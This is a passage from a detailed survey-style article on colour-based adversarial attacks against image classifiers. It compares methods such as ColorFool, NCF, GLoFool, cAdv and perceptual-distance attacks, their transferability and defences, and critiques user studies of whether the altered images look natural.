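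Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet-type images. The table shows each classifier's error rate on adversarial images made to fool ResNet-18. Unlike the ColorFool figures, these rates include images that the classifier already got wrong before the attack. The first row gives the error rates on the clean images. ViT-S is the only transformer in the table.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT-S |
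|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16.1% | 7.5% | 11.4% | 19.2% | 13.3% |
| random shifts | 93.4% | 37.0% | 46.9% | 31.3% | 44.5% |
| cAdv | 100.0% | 41.2% | 40.8% | 41.6% | 34.4% |
| ColorFool | 93.0% | 22.9% | 27.8% | 28.1% | 35.5% |
| NCF | 92.9% | 66.7% | 72.1% | 48.3% | 53.0% |

With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, NCF is no stronger than the other attacks on ResNet-18, but its images transfer far better to other models. This lead depends on the surrogate. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NCF fooled ViT-S on 45.3% of images, while random shifts fooled it on 46.6%.

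Most of NCF's strength comes from its search. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, one random mixture per picture raised ResNet-50's error rate from 7.5% to 24.2%. Choosing the best of 50 mixtures raised it to 33.0%, and the full method raised it to 47.7%. Random shifts to arbitrary hues reached 36.5% in the same test, slightly more than NCF's realistic colours did with the best-of-50 search.

The attack's success also rose quickly as Yuan and colleagues added region types to the library, then levelled off after about 30 of the 150.

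The NCF paper also reports that some defences make the attack stronger, but the two compression defences seem to damage all images about equally. JPEG compression raised VGG-19's error rate from 57.7% to 62.6% on NCF images and from 11.4% to 17.4% on clean ones, which is a slightly bigger increase. ComDefend, a learned compression method, shows the same pattern. The only partial exception is NRP, a network that tries to clean images of adversarial changes, which raised the error rate by 8.5 points on NCF images and 5.4 on clean ones.

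### GLoFool and later work

*GLoFool* (Agarla and Cavallaro, 2024) combines changes to the whole picture with changes to each region. The attack needs only the classifier's predicted label. In each trial, it applies six photo filters, including contrast, saturation, sharpening and sepia, in random order and at random strengths. It then divides the picture into regions, about 52 on average, and shifts each region's a and b values in a random direction. The limit on this shift starts near zero and grows with each trial, for up to 1,500 trials.

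GLoFool's segmentation model outlines regions without labelling them. The attack therefore follows region boundaries but can't tell skin from wall, and it relies on small colour changes to keep the colours believable. GLoFool-Q, the version designed for image quality, can shift colours by up to 64 units. GLoFool-T, designed for transfer, allows up to 128 and returns the third image that fools the classifier instead of the first. The limit starts lower and grows over the trials. Against ResNet-18, GLoFool-T needed 131 trials on average, at which point the limit is only about 11 units. Against ConvNeXt-L, a newer and more accurate network, it needed 457, for a limit of about 39.

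Agarla and Cavallaro used 1,000 ImageNet-type images and counted label changes, so the rates in this table don't include mistakes on clean images. DeiT-B is a transformer.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 images on Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-L | ConvNeXt-L images on DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random shifts | 92.3% | 24.7% | 48.7% | 31.5% |
| ColorFool | 93.0% | 16.1% | 50.7% | 25.9% |
| NCF | 92.7% | 44.1% | 56.8% | 36.4% |
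| GLoFool-Q | 93.6% | 31.9% | 64.2% | 24.7% |
| GLoFool-T | 99.6% | 36.3% | 90.6% | 48.3% |

The older attacks fail on roughly half the images against ConvNeXt-L. GLoFool-T fails less often, but it needs both its filters and its region shifts to do so. The filters alone fooled ConvNeXt-L on 37% of images, and the region shifts alone on 58%. The region shifts matter less on ResNet-18, where the filters alone fooled the classifier on 90% of images. The images made there with filters alone also transferred to Inception-v3 more often than those made with region shifts alone (28% against 18%).

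Newer unrestricted attacks mostly use diffusion models, which generate or regenerate whole pictures. *NatADiff* (2025) describes one such attack and says that NCF transfers less well because it can change only the colours of an existing picture.

*Semantic Color Naturalness Breaker* (2026) uses knowledge of plausible colours to protect published greyscale photographs from unauthorised colouring. It adds small changes to the photographs that make colourisation networks give them implausible colours. It therefore attacks the kind of network that cAdv uses as a tool, rather than a classifier. Protection was weaker against a network not used to make the changes. Changes made against DeOldify and BigColor doubled the paper's score for implausible colour on those two networks but raised it by only 26% on DDColor.

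### How fair are the comparisons with random shifts?

All these papers use the 2018 attack as a baseline, but not all use the same version. Hosseini and Poovendran gradually widen the range of saturation shifts from zero in both directions. The formula printed in *ColorFool* draws the shift from 0 to 1 on every trial, so it never lowers saturation and adds 0.5 on average from the first trial. A white cloud could easily turn strong pink, with an RGB value of (255, 128, 128).

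If the code matches the formula, the paper's own settings are partly responsible for the problem it reports, that random shifts "severely distort the colors of all regions". Large hue shifts would still produce strange colours with the original settings, though probably less garish ones.

Yuan and colleagues report using each competitor's default settings, and Agarla and Cavallaro ran the original code, so both versions should be close to the 2018 attack. Their results match the main result in *ColorFool*, that random shifts transfer better than ColorFool when ResNet-18 is the surrogate, so this finding doesn't depend on the altered saturation. It is less secure for stronger surrogates, since images made against ConvNeXt-L fooled ResNet-18 more often with ColorFool (52%) than with random shifts (47%).

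When Bhattad and colleagues tested targeted attacks on ImageNet, the random-shift attack produced the chosen label on only 1.2% of images, compared with more than 99% for cAdv. The 2018 paper reported 35.4% for random shifts, but on CIFAR-10, where each image has only nine wrong labels rather than ImageNet's 999.

The random-shift attack also stops at the first wrong label, while NCF keeps searching for the recolouring that most strongly fools its surrogate. An image that one network misclassifies by a larger margin is more likely to fool another, so this difference may explain as much of NCF's lead in transfer as its realistic colours do. A version of the random-shift attack that used all 1,000 trials and kept the most strongly misclassified image would test this, but none of these papers includes one.

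### Where content guidance fails

ColorFool's rules protect only what the segmentation network recognises. If the network mistakes a person in the background for part of a wall, the attack may paint that person green. An inaccurate outline causes a smaller error, such as a blue fringe round someone's hair. A network trained on full-sized scenes probably segments the tiny CIFAR-10 images badly.

It is unclear how often segmentation errors spoil a picture. Yuan and colleagues ran NCF with three segmentation networks, and its success rate against VGG-19 ranged from 68.0% to 72.1%, so the attack still fools classifiers when the segmentation changes. These rates do not measure whether the colours remain believable, and a segmentation error could even help the attacker by allowing a larger change.

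Even with perfect segmentation, the four categories omit many objects with characteristic colours, such as bananas, fire engines and flamingos, which ColorFool recolours as freely as walls. This matters on ImageNet, where the object to be classified is often an animal. In a photo of a frog in a pond, ColorFool would protect the colours of the water and reeds but could turn the frog purple. Yuan and colleagues observed colour distortion in ColorFool's unprotected regions. Agarla and Cavallaro found that its images deteriorate when the classifier is hard to fool. The average colour difference from the original, measured in CIELAB, rose from 27 units against ResNet-18 to 44 against ConvNeXt-L.

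Other failures come from recolouring regions separately when the same light affects them all. At sunset the sky is orange, and so is its reflection in a window. ColorFool's rules allow only blue or green for sky, so they shift the sky towards those colours but recolour the window along with the walls. The resulting blue sky looks unrealistic above a street in orange light. Autumn trees have the same problem, since the rules push red leaves towards green.

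NCF draws the colours for each type of region independently, so it can combine a sky from dusk with grass from noon. It then uses a single matrix to apply the result to the whole picture. This keeps the colours consistent with one another and preserves detail, but a dark sky in the mixture can also darken the grass and the car.

cAdv handles context better in principle, because its colourisation network sees the whole picture at once. But that network's uncertainty reflects the pictures it learned from, and an object can have many possible colours in general and only one in a particular scene. A team's shirts could be any colour, but eleven players in eleven colours would look wrong. Yuan and colleagues also note that cAdv tends to leave local patches of odd colour.

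All three papers call their images natural or realistic. Fazlija and colleagues showed images from three colour attacks to a large group of people and found that none of the three passed as unmodified.

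## Small colour changes to individual pixels

The attacks described so far can change colours visibly, but are designed to keep the result smooth or believable. Another family changes each pixel's colour separately, by amounts meant to be too small to see. A picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the usual size in these experiments, has 89,401 pixels, so the attacker has tens of thousands of numbers to adjust, as with ordinary norm-bounded noise. These attacks differ from such noise in the changes they allow or in how the size of a change is measured.

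### Noise in the saturation channel

SPGD, the 2023 attack in *Imperceptible adversarial attack on S channel of HSV colorspace*, changes only saturation. Hsiung and colleagues had used projected gradient descent to choose one saturation factor for a whole picture. Zhu, Yin and colleagues, who designed SPGD, apply the same principle to the saturation channel pixel by pixel:

1. Convert the picture to HSV.
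2. Compute the gradient for each pixel's saturation and use it to change that saturation.
3. Combine the new saturations with the original hue and value, and convert back to RGB.
4. Repeat until the classifier's label changes.

A change in saturation moves the three RGB components by different amounts. The table shows this for the burnt-orange pixel, with luma calculated from slightly more precise weights than before (0.299, 0.587 and 0.114):

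| Saturation | Red | Green | Blue | Luma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 200 | 87.5 | 50 | 117 |
| 0.80 (original) | 200 | 80 | 40 | 111 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 72.5 | 30 | 106 |

Red doesn't change because it is the largest component and therefore equals value. Blue, the smallest, moves by 10 steps, and green moves by three quarters of that because it lies a quarter of the way from blue to red. The same change in saturation affects dark pixels less. In a pixel with a quarter of the brightness, (50, 20, 10), blue would move by only 2.5 steps.

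Tying the components together makes the attack less powerful. Suppose the classifier's loss rises by 0.002 for each step of green and falls by 0.001 for each step of blue (invented figures). An ordinary attack would raise green and lower blue. SPGD has to move both in the same direction, so it does best by lowering saturation. At 0.75, the rise in green adds 0.015 to the loss and the rise in blue subtracts 0.010, for a net gain of 0.005. Separate changes of the same size would have added 0.025.

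In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues report a high success rate with small pixel changes. They also claim that their attack has higher structural similarity, less perceptible changes, fewer iterations and a shorter running time than the other attacks they compared, but they give no figures for these advantages in the abstract. The number of iterations is a weak basis for comparison because an attacker can reduce it by taking larger steps.

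Saturation noise can be noticeable. As the table shows, it also changes luma, which adds some light and dark speckle, and it can tint white areas, as the random-shift attack does.

Kumagai and colleagues (2024) also worked on imperceptible changes, to hue as well as saturation. *Reversible Adversarial Attack based on Pixel Smoothing in HSV* (Lyu, Sun and Yin, 2024) uses HSV changes to protect private pictures. The method alters each picture so that neural networks misclassify it, and hides enough information in the picture to restore the original exactly. Lyu and Yin also worked on SPGD.

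### Is colour a good place to hide an attack?

People see fine detail in brightness better than in colour, which is why JPEG files store colour more coarsely. Putting all the noise into colour would therefore make an attack harder to notice, but classifiers also seem to be more sensitive to brightness than to colour.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space* (2020), Pestana and colleagues found that ordinary gradient attacks mostly change a pixel's luma (Y) rather than its two colour coordinates (Cb and Cr). Attacks that kept only the Y part of the change did better. Against a ResNet, across five small limits on the change, an iterative attack scored between 63.0% and 90.6%, and its Y-only version scored between 78.6% and 100%.

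*The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI* (2020) tested a one-step gradient attack with luma changes set to zero, so that only colour changed. The attack generally found no adversarial example, and it left coloured textures that made the picture look more altered. However, one-step attacks are weak. In *Adversarial Image Generation by Spatial Transformation in Perceptual Colorspaces*, Aydin and Temizel (2023) cite earlier work from their own group in which colour-only noise fooled networks but was visible. The main difficulty seems to be that the colour noise needed to fool a classifier is easy to see.

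### Limiting the colour difference that people see

One approach is to allow any colour change but penalise more visible changes more heavily. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) illustrate the idea in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* with a small patch of vivid green, (15, 240, 15). Random noise of up to 15 steps is visible in the green component but not in the blue, even though identical noise in either component has the same size under an RGB norm.

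Zhao and colleagues measure visibility with CIEDE2000, a standard formula for the difference between two colours:

ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R_T × (ΔC/S_C) × (ΔH/S_H)]

ΔL, ΔC and ΔH are the differences in lightness, chroma (colourfulness) and hue, taken from a version of CIELAB that gives colour as a distance from grey and an angle. S_L, S_C, S_H and R_T are corrections fitted to large studies of human colour judgements. (The full formula has three more constants, normally set to 1.)

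The corrections matter because people notice a given change of chroma less in a vivid colour. S_C equals 1 + 0.045 times the average chroma of the two colours. If a grey pixel moves 5 units towards yellow, S_C is about 1.1 and ΔE is about 4.5. If the burnt-orange pixel, whose chroma is about 65, becomes 5 units more colourful, S_C is about 4.0 and ΔE is only 1.2. An attack that minimises ΔE therefore tends to change vivid areas.

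Zhao and colleagues build this measure into a well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner, C&W, which minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + λ × max(Z_y − Z_other, −κ)

Z_y is the classifier's raw score for the correct label, and Z_other is the highest score for any other label. With κ = 0, the second term stops falling once a wrong label's score equals the correct label's. With κ = 40, it keeps falling until the wrong label's score is 40 points higher, which gives a more confident mistake. The modified attack, PerC-C&W, replaces the first term with ‖ΔE‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared colour differences over all pixels.

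PerC-C&W is slow because it has to search for a suitable λ for every picture. A second attack, PerC-AL, needs no λ:

1. If the classifier still gives the right label, change the picture in the direction that most favours a wrong one.
2. If the label is already wrong, change the picture in the direction that most reduces ‖ΔE‖₂.
3. Clip the components to the valid range and round them to whole steps.
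4. Repeat for a fixed number of iterations, then return the misclassified version with the smallest ‖ΔE‖₂.

The picture thus crosses back and forth over the boundary between two labels, and the search keeps the least visible crossing.

### What the perceptual measure gains

Zhao and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet-type pictures. The table gives their untargeted results at the largest search budgets. DDN, like C&W, looks for a small L2 norm, but it is faster. The colour differences are typical (root-mean-square) values per pixel, calculated by dividing the paper's whole-picture figures by 299, the square root of the number of pixels.

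| Attack | What it keeps small | Largest change in a component, in steps of 255 | Colour difference, κ = 0 | Colour difference, κ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iterative gradient attack | L∞ norm | 1.0 | 0.86 | 1.93 |
| C&W | L2 norm | 3.7 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| DDN | L2 norm | 4.1 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| PerC-C&W | ΔE | 6.6 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| PerC-AL | ΔE | 8.9 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Every attack had a 100% success rate, except the iterative attack (99.9%) and DDN (98.1%) at κ = 40. The iterative attack has the smallest maximum change but by far the largest colour difference, because it alters nearly every pixel. In targeted attacks, PerC-AL's largest change to any colour component averaged 17 steps, yet its colour difference was half of DDN's.

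The PerC attacks minimise colour difference, so their good results on that measure don't prove that people would notice the changes less. As a rule of thumb, the smallest noticeable difference is a ΔE of about 1. At κ = 0, C&W and DDN are both well below that on average, although individual pixels can exceed it. Zhao and colleagues concede that the advantage of PerC may be slight when changes are small. The case for a visible advantage is stronger at κ = 40, where C&W and DDN come close to the threshold, but Zhao and colleagues support it with sample pictures and did not test it with people.

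Raising the confidence parameter κ did little to help adversarial images fool other networks. On 767 pictures that all four networks classified correctly, PerC-AL images made against Inception-v3 with κ = 40 fooled GoogLeNet 4.3% of the time, VGG-16 7.2% and ResNet-152 2.4%. C&W images fooled them 3.1%, 5.1% and 1.7% of the time. Random-shift images made against Inception-v3 transferred far better in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

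The method is weakest in smooth areas with little colour, such as an overcast sky, where neither vivid colour nor texture can hide the changes. Zhao and colleagues partly address this by discounting ΔE in areas where neighbouring pixels already vary, so that more of the noise goes into textures such as grass or fur. *IAP* (2025) applies a related idea to adversarial patches, which confine the change to one part of the picture. It looks for a place where the patch will be hard to see and uses an update rule that gives priority to keeping colours constant.

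### Moving colour while lightness stays in place

Noise can give a pixel a colour that occurs nowhere near it. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by taking each pixel's new colour from its surroundings. The attack adapts StAdv, the warping attack that Laidlaw and Feizi combined with ReColorAdv. StAdv moves whole pixels, which can bend the edges of objects. The chroma-shift attack moves only the two colour coordinates and leaves luma unchanged, so edges between light and dark do not bend.

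The attack gives every pixel (i, j) an arrow (Δi, Δj), which points to the place where the pixel gets its new colour. That place usually lies between pixels, so the attack averages the four nearest:

new colour at (i, j) = Σ colour(p, q) × (1 − |p − i − Δi|) × (1 − |q − j − Δj|)

where the sum runs over those four pixels (p, q). Gradients pass through this formula, so the attacker can adjust all the arrows together to fool the classifier.

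Suppose the burnt-orange pixel (200, 80, 40) sits beside the pale green one, (120, 200, 153), and its arrow points 0.3 of a pixel towards the green. In YCbCr the orange pixel is about (111, 88, 191) and the green one (171, 118, 92). The orange pixel's Y stays at 111, while its Cb and Cr become a mix of 70% its own values and 30% its neighbour's, which gives Cb = 97 and Cr = 161. Back in RGB it is (158, 98, 56), a duller brown. Red has fallen by 42 steps, far outside the usual norm limit, but luma is unchanged.

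The 2021 attack uses YUV, a close relative of YCbCr. In 2023, Aydin and Temizel extended the attack to YCbCr and CIELAB and ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 1,000 pictures. Some of their tests limit each arrow to less than one pixel in either direction. The LPIPS scores, where lower means more similar, are averages over the successful attacks with κ = 10.

| What moves | Length of arrows | Success, κ = 0 | Success, κ = 10 | LPIPS |
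|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole pixels (RGB) | any | 100% | 100% | 0.327 |
| Cb and Cr | any | 95.0% | 83.8% | 0.019 |
| a and b | any | 95.7% | 87.3% | 0.022 |
| whole pixels (RGB) | under 1 pixel | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.222 |
| Cb and Cr | under 1 pixel | 86.1% | 47.0% | 0.012 |
| a and b | under 1 pixel | 89.2% | 53.2% | 0.014 |

The colour-only attacks can't reach a 100% success rate, because 3.2% of the pictures are greyscale and have no colour to change. They also work less well on pictures in a single colour, because each pixel's neighbours are nearly the same colour as the pixel itself.

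The gap in LPIPS overstates the benefit. For this comparison, Aydin and Temizel removed the term that keeps StAdv's warping smooth, and without it neighbouring pixels can drift apart. In the 2021 paper, which doesn't mention removing the term, StAdv scored 0.021 and the unrestricted chroma shift 0.009 on pictures of the same kind. On CIFAR-10, C&W noise matched the short-arrow version's LPIPS of 0.006 and fooled the network on every image, while the short-arrow version fooled it on 88.8%.

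Aydin and colleagues showed participants an original picture beside a second one and asked, with no time limit, whether the second was the same or slightly distorted. People answered "the same" for 87.0% of identical pairs, 77.5% of chroma-shifted pictures and 50.5% of StAdv pictures. They therefore called 13% of identical pairs distorted. If they did the same for 13% of the changed pictures in which they noticed nothing, they noticed the chroma shift about 11% of the time and StAdv's warping about 42% of the time. The test was demanding because the original was there for comparison, but it used only ten pictures. The paper also reports 1,860 answers, although 77 people giving 30 answers each should have produced 2,310.

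Visible flaws can still appear where red meets grey. Combining a red pixel's colour with a grey pixel's luma may produce a value outside the RGB range, and clipping that value changes the luma, which the attack was supposed to preserve.

Keeping luma fixed also gives the defender an obvious countermeasure, converting pictures to grey. This makes a chroma-shifted picture identical to its original, apart from clipping and rounding. But the conversion lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 93.7% to 86.3% for CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 79.5% for the ImageNet-type pictures. Aydin and Temizel suggest a gentler defence, storing one colour value for each small group of pixels, as many JPEG files do. This would average out much of the difference between neighbouring pixels' colour shifts.

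### Why filters remove noise but not a uniform shift

If five neighbouring burnt-orange pixels each have a blue component of 40, saturation noise might change the five blues to 30, 50, 40, 50 and 30. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which is still 40, so it restores the original. A uniform rise in saturation of 0.05 changes all five blues to 30, and the filter leaves them there because the neighbourhood contains no trace of the original value.

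Another common filter rounds each component to fewer levels. With 16 levels, spaced 17 steps apart, blue values of 40 and 30 both round to 34, so the change disappears. Rounding can also enlarge a change. The same saturation change moves green from 80 to 72.5, and these values round to 85 and 68. In *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on such filters, rounding to 16 levels raised accuracy on images from the L2 version of the C&W attack to 84% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.7 points.

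*ColorFool* compares both kinds of attack under rounding, median filtering and JPEG compression. Its detection test flags a picture as adversarial if filtering changes the classifier's output by more than a threshold, set so that the test also flags 5% of clean pictures. The table shows how many adversarial images, made from photographs of places to fool ResNet-50, went undetected.

| Attack | Images that escaped detection |
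|---|---|
| DeepFool (small L2 noise) | 1% |
| iterative gradient attack | 5% |
| SparseFool (changes to few pixels) | 11% |
| iterative gradient attack with smoothed gradients | 19% |
| random shifts | 73% |
| ColorFool | 75% |

*ColorFool* attributes the difference partly to spatial frequency, meaning how quickly a change varies from pixel to pixel. The smoothed attack fits this explanation because its noise varies more gradually than the other noise and escapes more often. To undo a uniform shift, a defender has to estimate the colours afresh, as Jiang and colleagues did with their colouring network.

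The test did not include SPGD, the PerC attacks or chroma shifts. Some perceptual noise survives filtering better than ordinary noise. PerC-C&W survived JPEG compression and rounding better than C&W in every case that Zhao and colleagues tried, and PerC-AL survived better than DDN, probably because the PerC attacks make larger RGB changes. The plain iterative attack survived best, but its noise was more visible. *Demiguise Attack* (2021), which also optimises for perceptual similarity, reports a similar advantage over norm-bounded noise, though its success rates fell as the filters grew stronger.

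An attacker who knows about the filter can also design noise that still fools the classifier after filtering. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), the attackers did this by treating a median filter as part of the classifier. They succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image they tried, with noise no larger than they would have needed without the filter.

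## Do the altered images look natural and keep their meaning?

If someone turns a photograph of a green frog purple, most people can still name the animal. They would probably also guess that someone had edited the picture, and with the original beside it they could hardly miss the change. Papers on colour attacks often run these judgements together under words such as "natural", "realistic" and "imperceptible". They are separate claims, and each needs its own experiment:

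- The object is still recognisable. To test this, researchers would ask people to name it.
- The picture looks unmodified. Here they would show the altered picture alone and ask whether someone has edited it.
- The change is invisible. Here they would show the altered picture beside the original and ask whether the two differ.

If nobody can see a change even beside the original, the altered image almost certainly looks natural and keeps its meaning. But an image can also meet those two conditions when the change is visible. For example, a beige wall recolored pale blue can look ordinary on its own but obviously different beside the original. Many attackers would accept that difference, because viewers seldom have the original for comparison.

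### What "semantic" and "natural" refer to

Papers differ on whether "semantic" describes the altered image or the method used to make it. Hosseini and Poovendran call an altered image "semantic" if it still shows the same object, such as a frog recoloured purple. *ColorFool* uses the word for the region categories, such as sky and vegetation, that guide the recolouring. Qiu and colleagues use it for edits to a single attribute, such as hair colour.

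"Natural" has different meanings in these papers. Hosseini and Poovendran want natural-looking images "so as to be undetectable by current defense methods", a requirement about software that a uniform hue shift meets. They also write that the perturbation is not visible, which is a claim about people. In *ColorFool*, a colour is natural if people expect it for that kind of region.

Fazlija and colleagues compare altered images with real ones from the same collection, so they don't have to define naturalness. This makes sense for ImageNet, which contains many old photographs with low resolution and odd lighting. An altered picture with a yellow cast may fit in there, even if it would look wrong among modern photographs.

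### Classes that depend on colour

Fazlija and colleagues also define "same object" in a way researchers could measure. The label that people choose most often must be the same for the altered image as for the original. They did not test this, because their participants judged whether pictures looked modified and never named an object. The user studies of cAdv and of Qiu's attribute edits didn't ask for labels either. The closest evidence is the 2017 experiment in which people still recognised traffic signs in negative images.

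The gap hardly matters for frogs and trucks, because few people need colour to tell them apart. But ImageNet has finer distinctions, and an example picture in the paper by Fazlija and colleagues belongs to its "green lizard" class. Each of the six attacks they tested produced a version of the picture that fooled their network, and the version from Natural Color Fool (NCF) has prominent, unrealistic red colouring.

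People would presumably still call the red animal a lizard. But ImageNet has several lizard classes, and a person choosing among them could no longer use the color in the class's name as a clue. If most people then chose a different lizard, the altered picture would not meet the definition, and the network's new answer would not clearly be a mistake. ImageNet also separates red foxes from grey foxes, so the problem affects more than one class. Success rates on ImageNet probably include some images whose correct label has become debatable, though nobody seems to have counted them.

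### The dispute over random shifts

Hosseini and Poovendran describe their random-shift images as "smooth and natural-looking". *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, which introduced cAdv, calls them "easily distinguishable by human". According to *ColorFool*, even small variations in hue and saturation can cause large, perceivable distortions.

None of these papers tested random-shift images on people. Bhattad and colleagues ran a user study of several attacks but left the random-shift attack's entry blank. They support their criticism with sample pictures. *ColorFool* also relies on sample pictures, and its version of the attack seems to raise saturation more than the original did.

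The two sides also looked at different images. The 2018 images come from CIFAR-10 and are only 32 pixels wide, so a purple animal is a small blur and viewers can't see much skin, fur or foliage whose colour might look wrong. The critics show larger photographs, where strange colours are more obvious. Both descriptions may have been reasonable for the images each side used.

### Choosing between two pictures

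The cAdv study followed a procedure used in earlier work on image synthesis and in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced the warping attack StAdv. In the 2018 study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw an altered image beside its original for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. If they couldn't tell the difference, they should have chosen the altered image half the time. Across 2,740 choices by 93 people, they chose it 47.0% of the time, give or take 2 percentage points.

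A simple calculation makes such scores easier to read. Suppose people recognise the altered image on a share d of trials and guess on the rest. They then choose it on (1 − d)/2 of all trials, so

d = 1 − 2 × (share of trials on which people chose the altered image)

For StAdv this gives d = 6%. Yet in Aydin and colleagues' same-or-distorted test, people noticed StAdv's warping about 42% of the time. The two tests used different pictures and settings, and they also asked different questions. Someone can see that two pictures differ without knowing which one is real, especially after a two-second glance.

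Bhattad and colleagues showed each pair for three seconds and gave workers five minutes to answer. They used 200 altered images per attack. In total, 598 people took part, and at least ten judged each pair. The researchers also made two deliberately strong versions of norm-bounded noise to compare with cAdv's large changes. In the table, k is the number of colour groups that cAdv is meant to keep close to their true colours, and the last column comes from the formula above.

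| Attack | Average largest change in a component, in steps of 255 | Altered image chosen | Implied detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| two ordinary noise attacks | 13–14 | 49.7–50.6% | about 0–1% |
| stronger noise | 54 | 35.5% | 29% |
| strongest noise | 88 | 33.2% | 34% |
| cAdv, k = 8 | 108 | 47.6% | 5% |
| cAdv, k = 4 (the usual setting) | 114 | 47.3% | 5% |
| cAdv, k = 2 | 125 | 43.7% | 13% |

People are evidently far less likely to notice smooth colour changes than noise of similar or smaller size. This is good evidence that pixel distance poorly predicts what people notice. The paper's further conclusion that cAdv's changes are imperceptible is less well supported.

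The results for separate classes make it unclear which pictures workers were comparing. With ordinary noise of about 13 steps, workers chose the altered picture 75% of the time for mergansers, a kind of duck, but only 27% of the time for photocopiers. If each altered picture had been shown beside its own original, both figures should have been close to 50%. Bhattad and colleagues remark that workers favoured some classes over others, but this could affect the result only if some altered pictures were shown beside a different picture's original. Such pairs would also explain how 200 images produced 600 unique pairs, though the paper doesn't state exactly how the images were paired.

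If workers did not see each altered image beside its original, the study measures whether the images look realistic alone more than whether the change is noticeable. The attacks used the same 200 pictures, so their scores are still comparable. Workers chose cAdv's pictures less often than pictures with small noise from the C&W attack in eight of the ten classes, all except nautilus shells and umbrellas. The average difference was about 3 points.

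Zhao and colleagues found that people preferred ReColorAdv's images to AdvCF's by two to one. This only ranks the two attacks, and both sets of images could still look edited.

### Rating one picture at a time

Fazlija and colleagues tested the claim that altered images look unmodified, using a procedure they call SCOOTER. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online research service, and each participant went through three stages:

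1. A colour-vision test with five pictures, all of which the participant had to answer correctly. The researchers included it because people who can't distinguish some colours would miss some of the changes.
2. A comprehension check with six pairs of photographs, one of each pair edited by hand. The participant had to find the edited one in at least five pairs.
3. The main task, with 106 pictures in random order. Fifty were real, fifty came from one attack, and six checked whether the participant was paying attention. Anyone who failed two or more of these six checks dropped out of the results.

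Participants rated each picture from −2 (definitely modified) through 0 (unsure) to +2 (definitely real). They saw pictures one at a time and did not necessarily see both versions of the same photograph. The 346 people whose answers counted gave 17,300 ratings to real images and the same number to altered ones. The random-shift attack had 74 raters, cAdv and NCF had 61 each, and three diffusion-based attacks had 50 each.

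The study gave viewers several reasons to suspect editing. Its advertisement included a question about how good they were at detecting modified images, the instructions listed unnatural colouring as a sign of editing, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. Half the pictures in the main task were altered. Someone scrolling past a single picture would surely miss more alterations, so the ratings come from a demanding test of naturalness.

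The researchers selected 2,966 clean photographs from the ImageNet validation set, mostly three per class, that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified correctly and with high confidence. They then altered these photographs and showed the raters only the images that fooled the network.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random shifts | 14.2% | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.98 |
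| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.11 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.87 |

The average random-shift image was rated close to "probably modified". On this evidence, the critics of the 2018 paper were right about its images, but cAdv, which some of those critics designed, did worse.

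The gap is more informative than the altered images' rating alone, because participants judge each picture partly against the others they see. Real pictures received their highest average rating when shown alongside NCF's conspicuously coloured images, but participants were less sure of the real pictures too when the altered ones had AdvPP's subtler edits.

Individual ratings of altered images varied around the average, with a standard deviation of 1.17 across all six attacks, so some altered images probably passed as real. The participants were fairly young, with a median age of 29, and each used a different screen.

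### What a failed equivalence test means

An attack succeeds by this standard if people rate altered and real images almost equally. An ordinary significance test can't establish that, because it only measures evidence against the assumption that the average ratings are equal. A nonsignificant result may mean that the averages are equal or that the study was too small to reveal a difference.

Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the difference is too large. Let D be the average rating of real images minus that of altered ones. The attack passes only if the data reject both of these possibilities at the 5% level:

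- D < −0.2, meaning that people rate altered images clearly higher than real ones
- D > 0.2, meaning that people rate real images clearly higher

For every attack, the first possibility was rejected but the second was not, so no attack's images were shown to be equivalent to real ones.

Failing the equivalence test doesn't by itself prove a difference. Suppose a small study estimated D at 0.1, with a plausible range from −0.3 to 0.5. It would fail the test because D could exceed 0.2, but D could also be zero. Fazlija and colleagues are therefore too quick to treat the six failed tests as significant evidence of a difference.

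Their conclusion is still correct because the tests failed so badly. The p-value for the second possibility was 1.000 for all six attacks. The reverse test, which assumes that D is at most 0.2 and looks for evidence that it is larger, has a p-value of one minus that figure. Allowing for rounding, this is less than 0.0005, so the data strongly support a difference above 0.2. A seventh study, on an attack designed for transfer, had a p-value of 0.99985, which becomes 0.00015 in the reverse test.

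For random shifts, the gap between the ratings of real and altered images is almost ten times the bound and covers nearly half the rating scale. The smallest gap, for the seventh attack, is still five times the bound (−0.518 for altered images and 0.487 for real ones).

The researchers set the bound by simulation, repeatedly drawing groups of 50 participants from the three colour studies and recording each group's average rating of real images. In the random-shift study, this average ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, which is within 0.2 of the full group's 0.92. The bound therefore reflects variation among raters, not how large a difference would matter to an attacker. It may also be too narrow, since groups of 50 drawn from 61 or 74 people overlap heavily. However, the gaps are large enough that a somewhat wider bound would lead to the same conclusion.

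### Why did the simplest attack beat the other colour attacks?

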